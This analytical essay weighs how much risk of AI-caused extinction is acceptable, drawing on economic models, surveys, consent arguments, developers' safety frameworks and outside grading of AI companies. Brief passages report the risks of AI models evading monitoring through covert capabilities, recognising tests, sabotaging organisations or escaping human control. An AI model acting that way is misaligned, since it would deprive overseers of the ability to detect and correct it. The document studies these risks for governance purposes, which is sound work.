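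An AI catastrophe has nearly all of these features. Superintelligence would be new, researchers disagree about how it would behave, and ordinary people can do little to avoid the danger. Using a chatbot is voluntary, but an extinction would also kill people who never used one. Only the size of the promised benefits supports a higher limit.

These findings describe how people react to risks, but those reactions can be mistaken. For example, dread might make people reject a technology that would save many lives. Economists have tried to estimate how much risk would be reasonable if AI's benefits were as large as its supporters hope.

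### Jones's model

The best-known attempt is *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that a journal published in 2024. Jones imagines that society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1 percent for illustration.

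Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything, so it is worth doing as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption (10% ÷ 1%). As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and eventually they should switch the AI off.

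How soon they should do so depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), the value of life rises slowly, from six to ten times consumption only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. At a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is about 67 percent, so in this model society should accept about a one in three chance of extinction. Jones calls this result surprising in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an article from his institute, SIEPR.

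With a risk aversion of 2, the value of life reaches ten times consumption after consumption rises by only 57 percent, so society should stop using the AI after four and a half years, having taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2 percent chance of extinction each year, the break-even value of life falls to five times consumption. The value of life already exceeds that, so an average American shouldn't want to start using the AI, even with logarithmic utility.

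In the simple model, there is no growth without AI. Houlden (2024), in a summary also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds ordinary growth and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people would become richer even without AI.

### Why a ceiling on utility matters

The formula that Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use for utility, the value people get from consumption, makes the role of risk aversion easier to see:

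u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, θ is risk aversion, and death has a utility of zero. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of C, which grows without limit. Any θ above 1 caps utility at 1/(θ − 1). For example, when θ is 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1/C, which never exceeds 1.

Suppose people consume ten times the minimum. Under logarithmic utility, their utility is 2.3, and consuming 100 times the minimum would double it to 4.6, so they should be willing to accept an even chance of extinction or a tenfold rise in consumption. If θ is 2, their utility is 0.9, and even infinite wealth would only raise it to 1. However much consumption would rise, they should then refuse any gamble with more than a 10 percent chance of extinction.

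Growiec and Prettner apply this formula to a choice by a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who acts for everyone. Consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover of the economy. If AI does take over, everyone dies immediately with probability p, and otherwise consumption grows much faster forever. The planner adds up utility over all future years, giving later years less weight, and gets W₀ without the takeover and W₁ if the takeover goes well. The highest tolerable risk is the value of p at which (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀.

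With annual growth of 30 percent and an annual discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would tolerate a 45 percent chance of extinction if θ is 1, but only 0.28 percent if θ is 1.5 and 0.00115 percent if θ is 2. (The paper's text misprints 0.28 percent as 0.0028 percent, but its table is correct.) Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which fit most studies of individual behaviour, and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

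The two lower figures seem to support limits as strict as the regulators', but they depend heavily on the planner's starting level of consumption. We infer from the results that today's consumption must be about 47,000 times the survival minimum in the model. If utility has a ceiling, people that far above the minimum have almost nothing left to gain from growth. When θ is 2, the model values a year of life at about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones's figure is six.

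We can repeat the calculation with Jones's value of life and leave everything else unchanged:

| Risk aversion (θ) | Ceiling on utility | Value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner's model | Tolerable risk in their model | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11 years' consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 430 years' consumption | 0.28% | 16% |
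| 2 | 1 | 47,000 years' consumption | 0.00115% | 8% |

Higher risk aversion still lowers the tolerable risk, but by much less. A 10 percent chance of extinction would be acceptable with a θ of 1.5 and unacceptable with a θ of 2, and economists regard both values as reasonable. Jones's figure of six may be too low for this purpose, since economists estimate the value of life from small risks to individuals, and people may care more about the survival of humanity than about the sum of those individual risks. Growiec and Prettner say it is unclear whether we can infer anything about attitudes to extinction from attitudes to consumption, and ask readers to treat their results with caution.

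So the economic models don't show whether the leaders' probabilities are too high. They also assume that AI would produce growth of 10 or 30 percent. If AI only doubled the ordinary growth rate, the tolerable risk would be much lower.

### Longer lives

Extra wealth may be a weaker reason to take the risk than longer life. In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and AI may also make people live longer. In the table below, AI either raises growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year or makes consumption infinite immediately. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

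| Risk aversion | Tolerable risk with 10% growth | With infinite consumption | With 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, doubling people's lifespans justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so we can weigh them directly against the chance of dying early. If AI could double lifespans, a 25 percent chance of extinction would pass Jones's test.

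*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this reasoning further. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work made extinction from AI widely discussed, thinks the choice is like that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have dangerous surgery, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence might cure ageing, so refusing to build it could also lead to deaths.

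His simplest calculation compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. An average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence instead kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. By the same calculation, a gain from 40 years to 60 would justify a risk of up to 33 percent.

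The 97 percent figure depends heavily on years of life in the distant future. If we discount future years at 3 percent and treat the risk of death as constant, the tolerable risk falls to about 44 percent, which is still well above any probability Amodei or Musk has stated.

Developers could wait to build superintelligence until it is safer, so they don't have to choose between building it now and never building it. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long they should wait. A delay reduces the risk of extinction, but people die of other causes in the meantime. Under most of his assumptions, the best delay is no more than a few years, though it can be longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. So even on his view, a developer can't justify a 10 percent risk just by pointing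 to the people AI might save if a short delay would make the risk much smaller.

### What existing people may owe to future ones

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. In a forum post introducing the paper, he warns that finding the best timing overall would require considering other factors. In 2003, he concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

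The number of future people explains the difference. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then prevent a trillion people from being born. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would let an expected 10 billion of them live, more than are alive today. A ten-year delay would cause at most about 620 million deaths, at the current rate of 170,000 a day.

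Someone who cares only about existing people can reply that a person who is never born loses nothing, a claim philosophers have debated for decades. But human extinction would also destroy things living people value, such as their children's futures and the projects they hope others will continue. Bostrom's life expectancy calculation doesn't include these losses.

It also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would think one is much worse, though they might disagree about which. Jones acknowledges a similar problem with his own models and says treating extinction as especially bad could lead to lower limits.

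Discounting can also make even certain extinction look acceptable if it is distant enough. With a θ of 1.5, growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity if it came at least 196 years after an AI takeover, a trade few people would consider good. Lowering the discount rate to 0.2 percent, which gives the future more weight, reduces the tolerable chance of immediate extinction from 0.28 to 0.08 percent.

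Giving more weight to the future can also justify taking more risk. Jones finds that it can raise the tolerable risk above 90 percent if AI permanently halves the death rate. Future generations would live longer too, and over a long enough period those extra years outweigh almost any one-off risk. But Jones compares using AI now with never using it. If waiting a few decades would make AI safer, future generations could have both longer lives and a better chance of being born.

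The mathematician Olle Häggström is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom considers. In *Full speed ahead* (2026), Häggström writes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He finds the case for rushing towards superintelligence "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

### What the public says

Surveys can show whether other people would accept the risk. Noetel reports that in the Queensland survey of 933 Australians, 80 percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Most respondents supported delays of 50 years. Half wouldn't accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

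The respondents were far more cautious than Bostrom's model, in which an extra 20 years of life would justify a risk of up to 33 percent. Half of them refused a 1 percent risk even when the benefits included a solution to climate change. If AI could end all deaths immediately, the ten-year delay would also lose more lives than it would be expected to save. Reducing the risk of extinction by 4.5 percentage points would save an expected 360 million of the eight billion people alive, but about 620 million would die during the delay. Respondents who supported the delay may have cared about future generations, or doubted that AI would cure death.

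They may also not have thought about the deaths at all. Noetel's article paraphrases the questions, so it isn't clear how the survey described a catastrophe or whether it told people what they would lose from a delay. It is also easy to support a delay when it is only hypothetical. People find small percentages hard to judge too, and respondents might have given similar answers if the survey had offered a reduction from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

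Noetel contrasts the finding that 94 percent want AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation with expert forecasts that put AI's risk 4,000 times higher. This finding is weaker evidence, because almost anyone would like a product to be as safe as an airliner if they had to give up nothing in return. The questions about delays and longer lives are more useful because they involve a trade-off.

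The survey also suggests that people distrust the companies that would be taking the risk. Only 23 percent of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 72 percent wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Someone who might accept a 1 percent risk from an institution they trusted could reasonably refuse the same risk from a company they didn't trust.

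Another Australian poll shows that worry about extinction is less common than support for caution. Roy Morgan, a polling company, surveyed 1,413 adults by text message in October 2025. One in four said that AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades, up from one in five in 2023. The poll did not measure how much risk people would accept. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (February 2026) reported that 46 percent of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but the group campaigns for regulation, and respondents' main worries were jobs, privacy and crime.

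American voters also favour caution. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, while 8 percent disagreed. The 82 percent is probably inflated, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys. But when voters had to choose between two policies, 66 percent preferred mandatory safety standards and only 21 percent preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems.

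The American survey had no question about what probability of catastrophe voters would tolerate. A voter could demand proof of control and still accept a small remaining risk. The participants also came from online panels that people choose to join, which may not represent voters who rarely use the internet. These surveys show that many people want more caution, but a regulator can't use them to choose between a limit of 1 percent and one in a million.

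### Risk without consent

Even if AI's benefits outweigh its dangers on average, that alone doesn't entitle a company to impose those dangers on everyone. Bostrom compares developing AI to surgery, but a competent adult can normally refuse surgery, even if it would probably extend their life. AI developers expose everyone to the danger, including people who object and children too young to consent.

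Bostrom could reply that a ban isn't voluntary either. A dying person who wants to take the gamble would lose that chance because healthier people refused. Everyone shares the outcome, so one group will have to accept a decision it opposed. But most legal systems are stricter about killing people than about failing to save them, and a developer that caused extinction would have killed everyone who refused.

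In democracies, governments decide which shared risks to accept on their citizens' behalf. The residents near a new airport don't each have a veto, and British ministers decided for Canvey Island's residents that the danger from its industrial sites was tolerable. A government could in principle do the same for AI, but it would have authority only over its own citizens, and an American company's system could kill people in Kenya or Peru who had no vote.

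Compensation can make an imposed risk fairer. A chemical company can pay its neighbours or insure itself against an accident, but nobody could compensate anyone after extinction. Developers would have to share the benefits beforehand, and a person who dies before AI delivers any cures would have borne the risk without benefiting from them.

People would also disagree about the gamble because they have different amounts to gain. If AI would give everyone another 20 years of life, then on Bostrom's simple count a person with 20 years left should accept a risk of up to 50 percent, while a child with 80 years left should accept at most 20 percent. Wealth also affects how much risk people would accept. In Jones's first model, with a risk aversion of 2, an average American would refuse an AI that carried a 2 percent chance of extinction each year, but anyone consuming less than about 86 percent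 of the American average would accept it for a while. Most people in the world consume less than that, so on this model a global vote might favour more risk than Americans would like. This assumes AI would make poor people richer too, which isn't guaranteed.

Growiec and Prettner suggest that the heads of AI companies have "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk", judging by their public appearances and careers. If they are right, the few executives who make the decision could impose on everyone a gamble that most people would refuse. In the example above, an executive with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction, while a planner with a risk aversion of 2 would refuse anything above 0.00115 percent. With Jones's value of life, the limits are 59 percent and 8 percent, so the executive would still accept a 10 percent risk and the planner would refuse it.

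Selfishness could have a similar effect even without a taste for risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should accept more, even if they value their own survival. They would enjoy the benefits themselves and give no weight to the future generations they endanger. Binder adds that better safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. For example, if a technique lowers the risk from 30 percent to 10 percent, a selfish developer who had been holding back might decide to go ahead.

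There is little direct evidence that AI executives think this way. Founding a company shows a willingness to risk money and reputation, which is different from being willing to risk everyone's lives, including their own. Altman has called a 10 percent chance of killing everybody unacceptable, which is hard to reconcile with the attitude Growiec and Prettner describe. A cautious executive might still go ahead, believing that rivals would build the technology anyway.

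## What AI developers use in place of a risk limit

The leading AI developers don't publish a ceiling on the probability that their systems will cause a catastrophe. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, developers promise that once a model could help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, they will make it hard to use the model that way. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance.

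### From a test to a safeguard

The details differ between companies, but a capability threshold usually works like this:

1. The company describes a way in which its models could cause great harm, such as helping terrorists grow a virus.
2. It identifies the ability that would make this possible and sets a threshold at that level.
3. It tests each new model for the ability. It might ask the model hard laboratory questions, or compare novices who have the model's help with novices who have only the internet.
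4. It judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, often leaving a margin because tests can miss abilities.
5. If the model has crossed it, the company adds safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) and better protection against theft of the model.
6. Executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

Anthropic followed roughly these steps for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, treats Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. The model had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below the second threshold. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used for two other models.

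A capability threshold determines when a company must act, but it doesn't measure how much risk remains afterwards. Koessler and colleagues point out that the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are, and how well society can defend itself. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. The safeguards stop 90 percent of them, and the model raises the chance of success by 1 in 1,000 for each of the two that get through. The extra risk of an attack is then about 1 in 500 a year. If 200 groups try, it is about 1 in 50. If 20 try and the safeguards stop 99 percent, it is about 1 in 5,000. In all three cases, the model is equally capable and the company has met its commitment.

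Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's second general assessment of its risks, mentions a gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had overlooked for eleven months. When the company disclosed the gap, it also raised its earlier rating of the risk from known weapons.

The main advantage of capability thresholds is that companies can test whether a model has reached them. A developer can find out whether its model answers questions about growing viruses, but it has little idea how many terrorists are trying to grow one. Governments have better information about terrorists, though they know less than the developer about what the model can do.

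### The case for explicit limits

Koessler and colleagues would prefer, in principle, to limit the risk itself. A risk limit applies directly to harm, whereas a company that judges danger by its models' capabilities may watch for the wrong ones. Risk limits also let a company hold different dangers to the same standard, for example by measuring both cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths.

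A limit also gives a company a reason to act on its risk estimates, which it could otherwise ignore. It leaves engineers free to choose the safeguards, so a regulator doesn't have to rewrite the rules whenever someone invents a better safeguard. And if the company or its regulator sets the limit in advance, as Kent recommended for colliders, executives can't look at an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

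Koessler and colleagues discuss four objections:

- **Nobody can estimate the risk well**, partly because researchers have a poor understanding of why the systems fail.
- **AI has too many uses.** Like an electricity company, an AI developer can't foresee everything customers will do with its product, or take responsibility for all of it.
- **Companies would have a reason to produce low estimates.**
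- **People disagree about what is acceptable.** Any limit depends on how much we value a life or future generations, and on how cautious to be when the evidence is poor.

A fairly good answer to the second objection is that a regulator could specify which harms count, since the law doesn't hold people responsible for everything they cause either. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with single events in which a product built solely by the AI developer causes enormous damage. Their answer to the fourth objection is that companies already make these choices implicitly.

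The first objection is the most serious, and they largely accept it. But it also applies to capability thresholds, because choosing a sensible threshold requires some view of how dangerous the ability is. When they wrote in 2024, companies seemed to consider mainly whether an ability could cause a disaster and not how likely it was to do so, which can make a threshold too strict or too lax.

Koessler and colleagues advise that limits should inform decisions without settling them, much as the US nuclear safety goals do. A company would start with a limit, trace the ways a model could cause harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. In the earlier example, if a regulator allowed an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and two groups got past the safeguards, the model could raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. The company would set its capability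 threshold at that level of help and use the threshold for everyday decisions. But if there were 200 groups in total instead of 20, the same threshold would allow ten times the intended risk, which is why Koessler and colleagues want other evidence and expert judgment to count too.

A limit can also affect a release directly without banning it. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

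For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit marginal risk, the risk that a system adds. They would state this added risk in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths. For a danger that AI itself creates, such as a system escaping human control, there is no earlier level of risk to subtract.

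### The companies' own documents

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3 in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. One covers known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage an organisation in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

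At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" for safety. For known weapons, the developer must argue that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic doesn't specify how large an increase is significant. If the annual chance of a catastrophic attack rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, it would double, but the absolute increase would be only 1 in 10,000.

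Anthropic's policy gives no probability of harm, though it contains precise numbers for other things. For example, Anthropic would count the fourth threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seemed set to accelerate further. The company must also show at least 200 employees the unredacted version of each Risk Report, its regular assessment of the dangers from its models.

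Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" give final approval. Anthropic has no equivalent of HSE's top band, where a risk is ordinarily unacceptable whatever its benefits. It presents the thresholds' safety standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to meet if its rivals don't. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow.

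The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open up entirely new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It doesn't specify a probability, and it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without giving a figure for what is sufficient. Koessler and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what models can do.

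The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines several of its "critical capability levels" partly by how much expected harm a model would add. Anyone applying that definition needs at least a rough probability, but the framework doesn't give one or set a maximum.

### The Seoul commitments and the EU code

Governments have encouraged developers to decide how much risk is too much, but haven't set a number themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a system if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments contain no probability. Companies may define their thresholds by estimates of risk, capabilities, safeguards or how people will use the model, and the large developers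 chose mainly capabilities.

The European Union goes further in its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. The company must also set its own criteria for acceptable risk, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

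The EU code requires companies to estimate the probability of harm, but the estimate can be in words instead of numbers, and the acceptance criteria are based mainly on levels of capability. A developer could describe a risk as "low", define low risks as acceptable, and satisfy this part of the code if it gave good enough reasons. Regulators could challenge those reasons, but the code sets no maximum for them to compare the estimate with.

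In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria before analysing the risk. The EU code could improve on current practice by making companies write down and explain their criteria, but it still allows the same company to choose the criteria, estimate the risk and judge the result.

### Twenty-five percent and "low"

A year after Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". The rating is based on Risk Reports that Amodei must approve as chief executive, so he appears to have endorsed both assessments.

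The rating covers one model, with its present abilities and safeguards, and only the danger that it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The 25 percent covers AI as a whole over an unstated number of years, including other companies' models and models that nobody has built yet. Someone could consistently believe that Opus 5.5 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that AI has a one in four chance of eventually causing one.

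It is still hard to know what "low" means. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases the rating on a chain of judgments. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around its monitoring undetected. It then considers how much harm several kinds of misalignment might do and whether the company would stop them. For instance, it thinks a model is "very unlikely" to have a severe, undiscovered flaw that affects its behaviour in general, and that if one did, the company's other safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

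Readers could attach very different numbers to those words. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 5 percent and "somewhat likely" to mean 60 percent, which leaves a 2 percent chance of a flaw that the safeguards don't contain. If one in ten such cases ended in extinction, the risk would be 1 in 500. A more confident reader might choose 0.1 percent and 75 percent, which would give 1 in 40,000. Over a year of use, the first risk would be 20 times HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000, and the second would be a quarter of it. Anthropic's policy doesn't give a number for "low", so readers can't tell which estimate is closer to what it means.

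### Whether many low risks add up

Each new model carries its own risk, so even low risks could add up to a large one over many releases. If each release has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30 releases at 1 percent each, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent, almost the same as Amodei's figure.

| Risk per release | Total after 30 independent releases |
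|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.35% | 10% |
| 1% | 26% |

The 1 percent is an assumption and doesn't come from Anthropic. But the number of releases is realistic, since Anthropic published more than one system card a month between late May and late September 2026. At one a month, a company would reach 30 in two and a half years. The 25 percent also covers the whole industry. If five companies each released 30 models, a risk of 0.2 percent per release would produce a total risk of 26 percent.

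The releases probably aren't independent, though, because Anthropic trains its models in similar ways and uses its experience with earlier models as evidence that the latest ones are safe. A hidden flaw in one model would probably affect others too. At the extreme, either all 30 models would cause a catastrophe or none would, and the total risk would stay at 1 percent. If no more than one of them would ever cause a catastrophe, the total would be 30 percent. It could be anywhere between those figures, and a shared flaw would push it towards 1 percent.

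Counting every release as a new danger may also overstate the total risk. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already available. Releasing such a model probably adds much less risk than releasing one that can do something new.

Assuming a constant risk per release is also unrealistic, because the models are becoming more capable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a similar rating. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) still rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The August Risk Report then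 raised the company's overall rating to "low".

If the risk started at 1 in 10,000 and grew by a quarter with each release, the first 15 releases would together carry a risk of about 1.1 percent, and a company could reasonably call the risk of each one very low. The thirtieth release alone would carry a risk of about 6.5 percent, and all 30 together would carry about 28 percent. A rising risk may be closer to what Amodei believes than 30 equal risks, because his warnings mostly concern systems more powerful than today's.

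If so, Anthropic's ratings would have to rise well above "low" before the most dangerous releases, and the company would have to notice in time. Its August report lists reasons it might not: its models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. If the risk jumped in a single release, the earlier ratings would give little warning.

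## Whether any developer can be called acceptably safe

Even if Amodei's 25 percent estimate were right, we couldn't infer from it how dangerous Anthropic is, because it covers AI as a whole. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, Amodei might well give the same number or a higher one. To judge a single developer, we have to decide how much of the total risk to attribute to it, and that depends on what "acceptably safe" means.

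### Three meanings and one example

A developer could be acceptably safe in any of these senses:

- It keeps the risk from its own activity below a fixed limit, such as Britain's 1 in 10,000 a year (the limit test).
- Its presence lowers the world's total risk (the net-risk test).
- It has reduced its risk as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP test).

A company's result on the limit test doesn't depend on how its rivals behave, but a dangerous company can pass the net-risk test if the alternative is worse.

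As an invented example, suppose AI has a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction within ten years if a certain company doesn't exist, and a 24 percent chance if it does. The difference could arise like this. Whoever builds superintelligence first determines whether humanity survives. If a rival is first, the chance of extinction is 25 percent. The company is more careful, so the chance is only 20 percent if it is first, and it has a one in five chance of winning the race. The total risk is then:

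0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 25% = 4% + 20% = 24%

The company passes the net-risk test. This is a serious point in its favour, because one percentage point of extinction risk is 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

The company fails the limit test. The 4 percent in the sum is the chance that its own system kills everyone. Spread over ten years, that is an annual risk of about 0.41 percent, or 41 times the British limit. To pass, the company would have to cut the danger of its own system from 20 percent to about 0.5 percent.

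The ALARP test can't rescue it, because in the British scheme precautions don't excuse a risk above the upper limit, save in exceptional cases.

The company would probably fail the ALARP test anyway. A 4 percent chance of extinction is 320 million expected deaths, so a precaution that cut this by a hundredth would prevent 3.2 million. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US agencies use, that precaution would be worth $32 trillion, so almost any safety measure or delay would count as reasonably practicable. But a long delay could also make the company lose the race, which would raise the total risk slightly, back to 25 percent, even if the delay had made the company's own system safer.

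### Problems with counting only the net effect

Someone who cares only about how many people die will want the company in the example to continue. The limit test is based instead on the idea that everyone is entitled to some protection from each company, whatever the others do. When two people separately light fires, and either fire alone would have burned down the same house, American courts have generally held both responsible. By the net-risk test, neither did any harm, because the other person's fire would have burned the house down anyway.

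The net-risk test is also a problem for people who care only about deaths, because every company can pass it at once. Suppose five companies each have a one in five chance of winning the race and a 20 percent chance of causing extinction if they win. A reckless sixth company, with a 25 percent chance of causing extinction if it wins, would replace any that quit. The total risk is 20 percent, and it would rise to 21 percent if any one of the five left. All five therefore pass the test, because each lowers the total risk given what the others are doing, but the risk of extinction is still 20 percent. If a government could stop all six, the risk would be close to zero.

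The result also depends on whether we compare the present with a world where the company closes today or one where it never existed. For example, founding the company might have sped up the race and raised the total risk from 15 to 24 percent. If closing it now would leave the reckless rivals in front and raise the risk to 25 percent, keeping it open lowers the risk by one percentage point, even though founding it added nine.

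A difference of one percentage point in the total risk from AI could still matter, even though nobody can measure that total to within ten points. We can know that seat belts save lives without knowing how many people will crash, and we could know that a careful company helps without knowing the total risk. But we would have to be confident that the company lowers the risk rather than raises it, and people disagree about that for every leading developer.

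### How outside reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to judge developers by an absolute standard. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They used a fixed scale of American school grades, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), so all nine companies could have failed.

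| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The existential safety grade, the most relevant here, covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that could match or exceed people, its monitoring of its own models, and its safety research. The reviewers found that even the three highest-scoring companies had no explicit strategy, and that they scored higher mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers.

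The overall grade can hide this weakness because it is the average of grades in six domains, including how openly a company shares information. A company with an A+ in the other five domains and an F in existential safety would average 3.58, which is a B+. The existential safety grade is a better starting point for judging whether a company might cause extinction.

We can't convert a D+ into a probability, so the Index doesn't show whether any company passes the limit test. It is more useful for the ALARP test, because the reviewers found obvious precautions that companies had not taken. No company had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm, and hardly any had arranged a fully independent review of their safety tests. These measures are far less burdensome than the delays in the earlier example, so a company that skips them can hardly claim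 to have done everything reasonably practicable.

Some of this may have changed since June. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI allows "at least some form of embedded evaluators", which suggests he isn't sure how much the evaluators can see.

The Index has limits as evidence. The institute relied mostly on public documents and couldn't verify the companies' claims. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, so some low grades partly reflect missing responses. The institute also campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe, and one of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit it until then. A company would lose credit on that indicator even if its leaders sincerely thought a ban was a mistake.

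The reviewers were especially critical of broken promises. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

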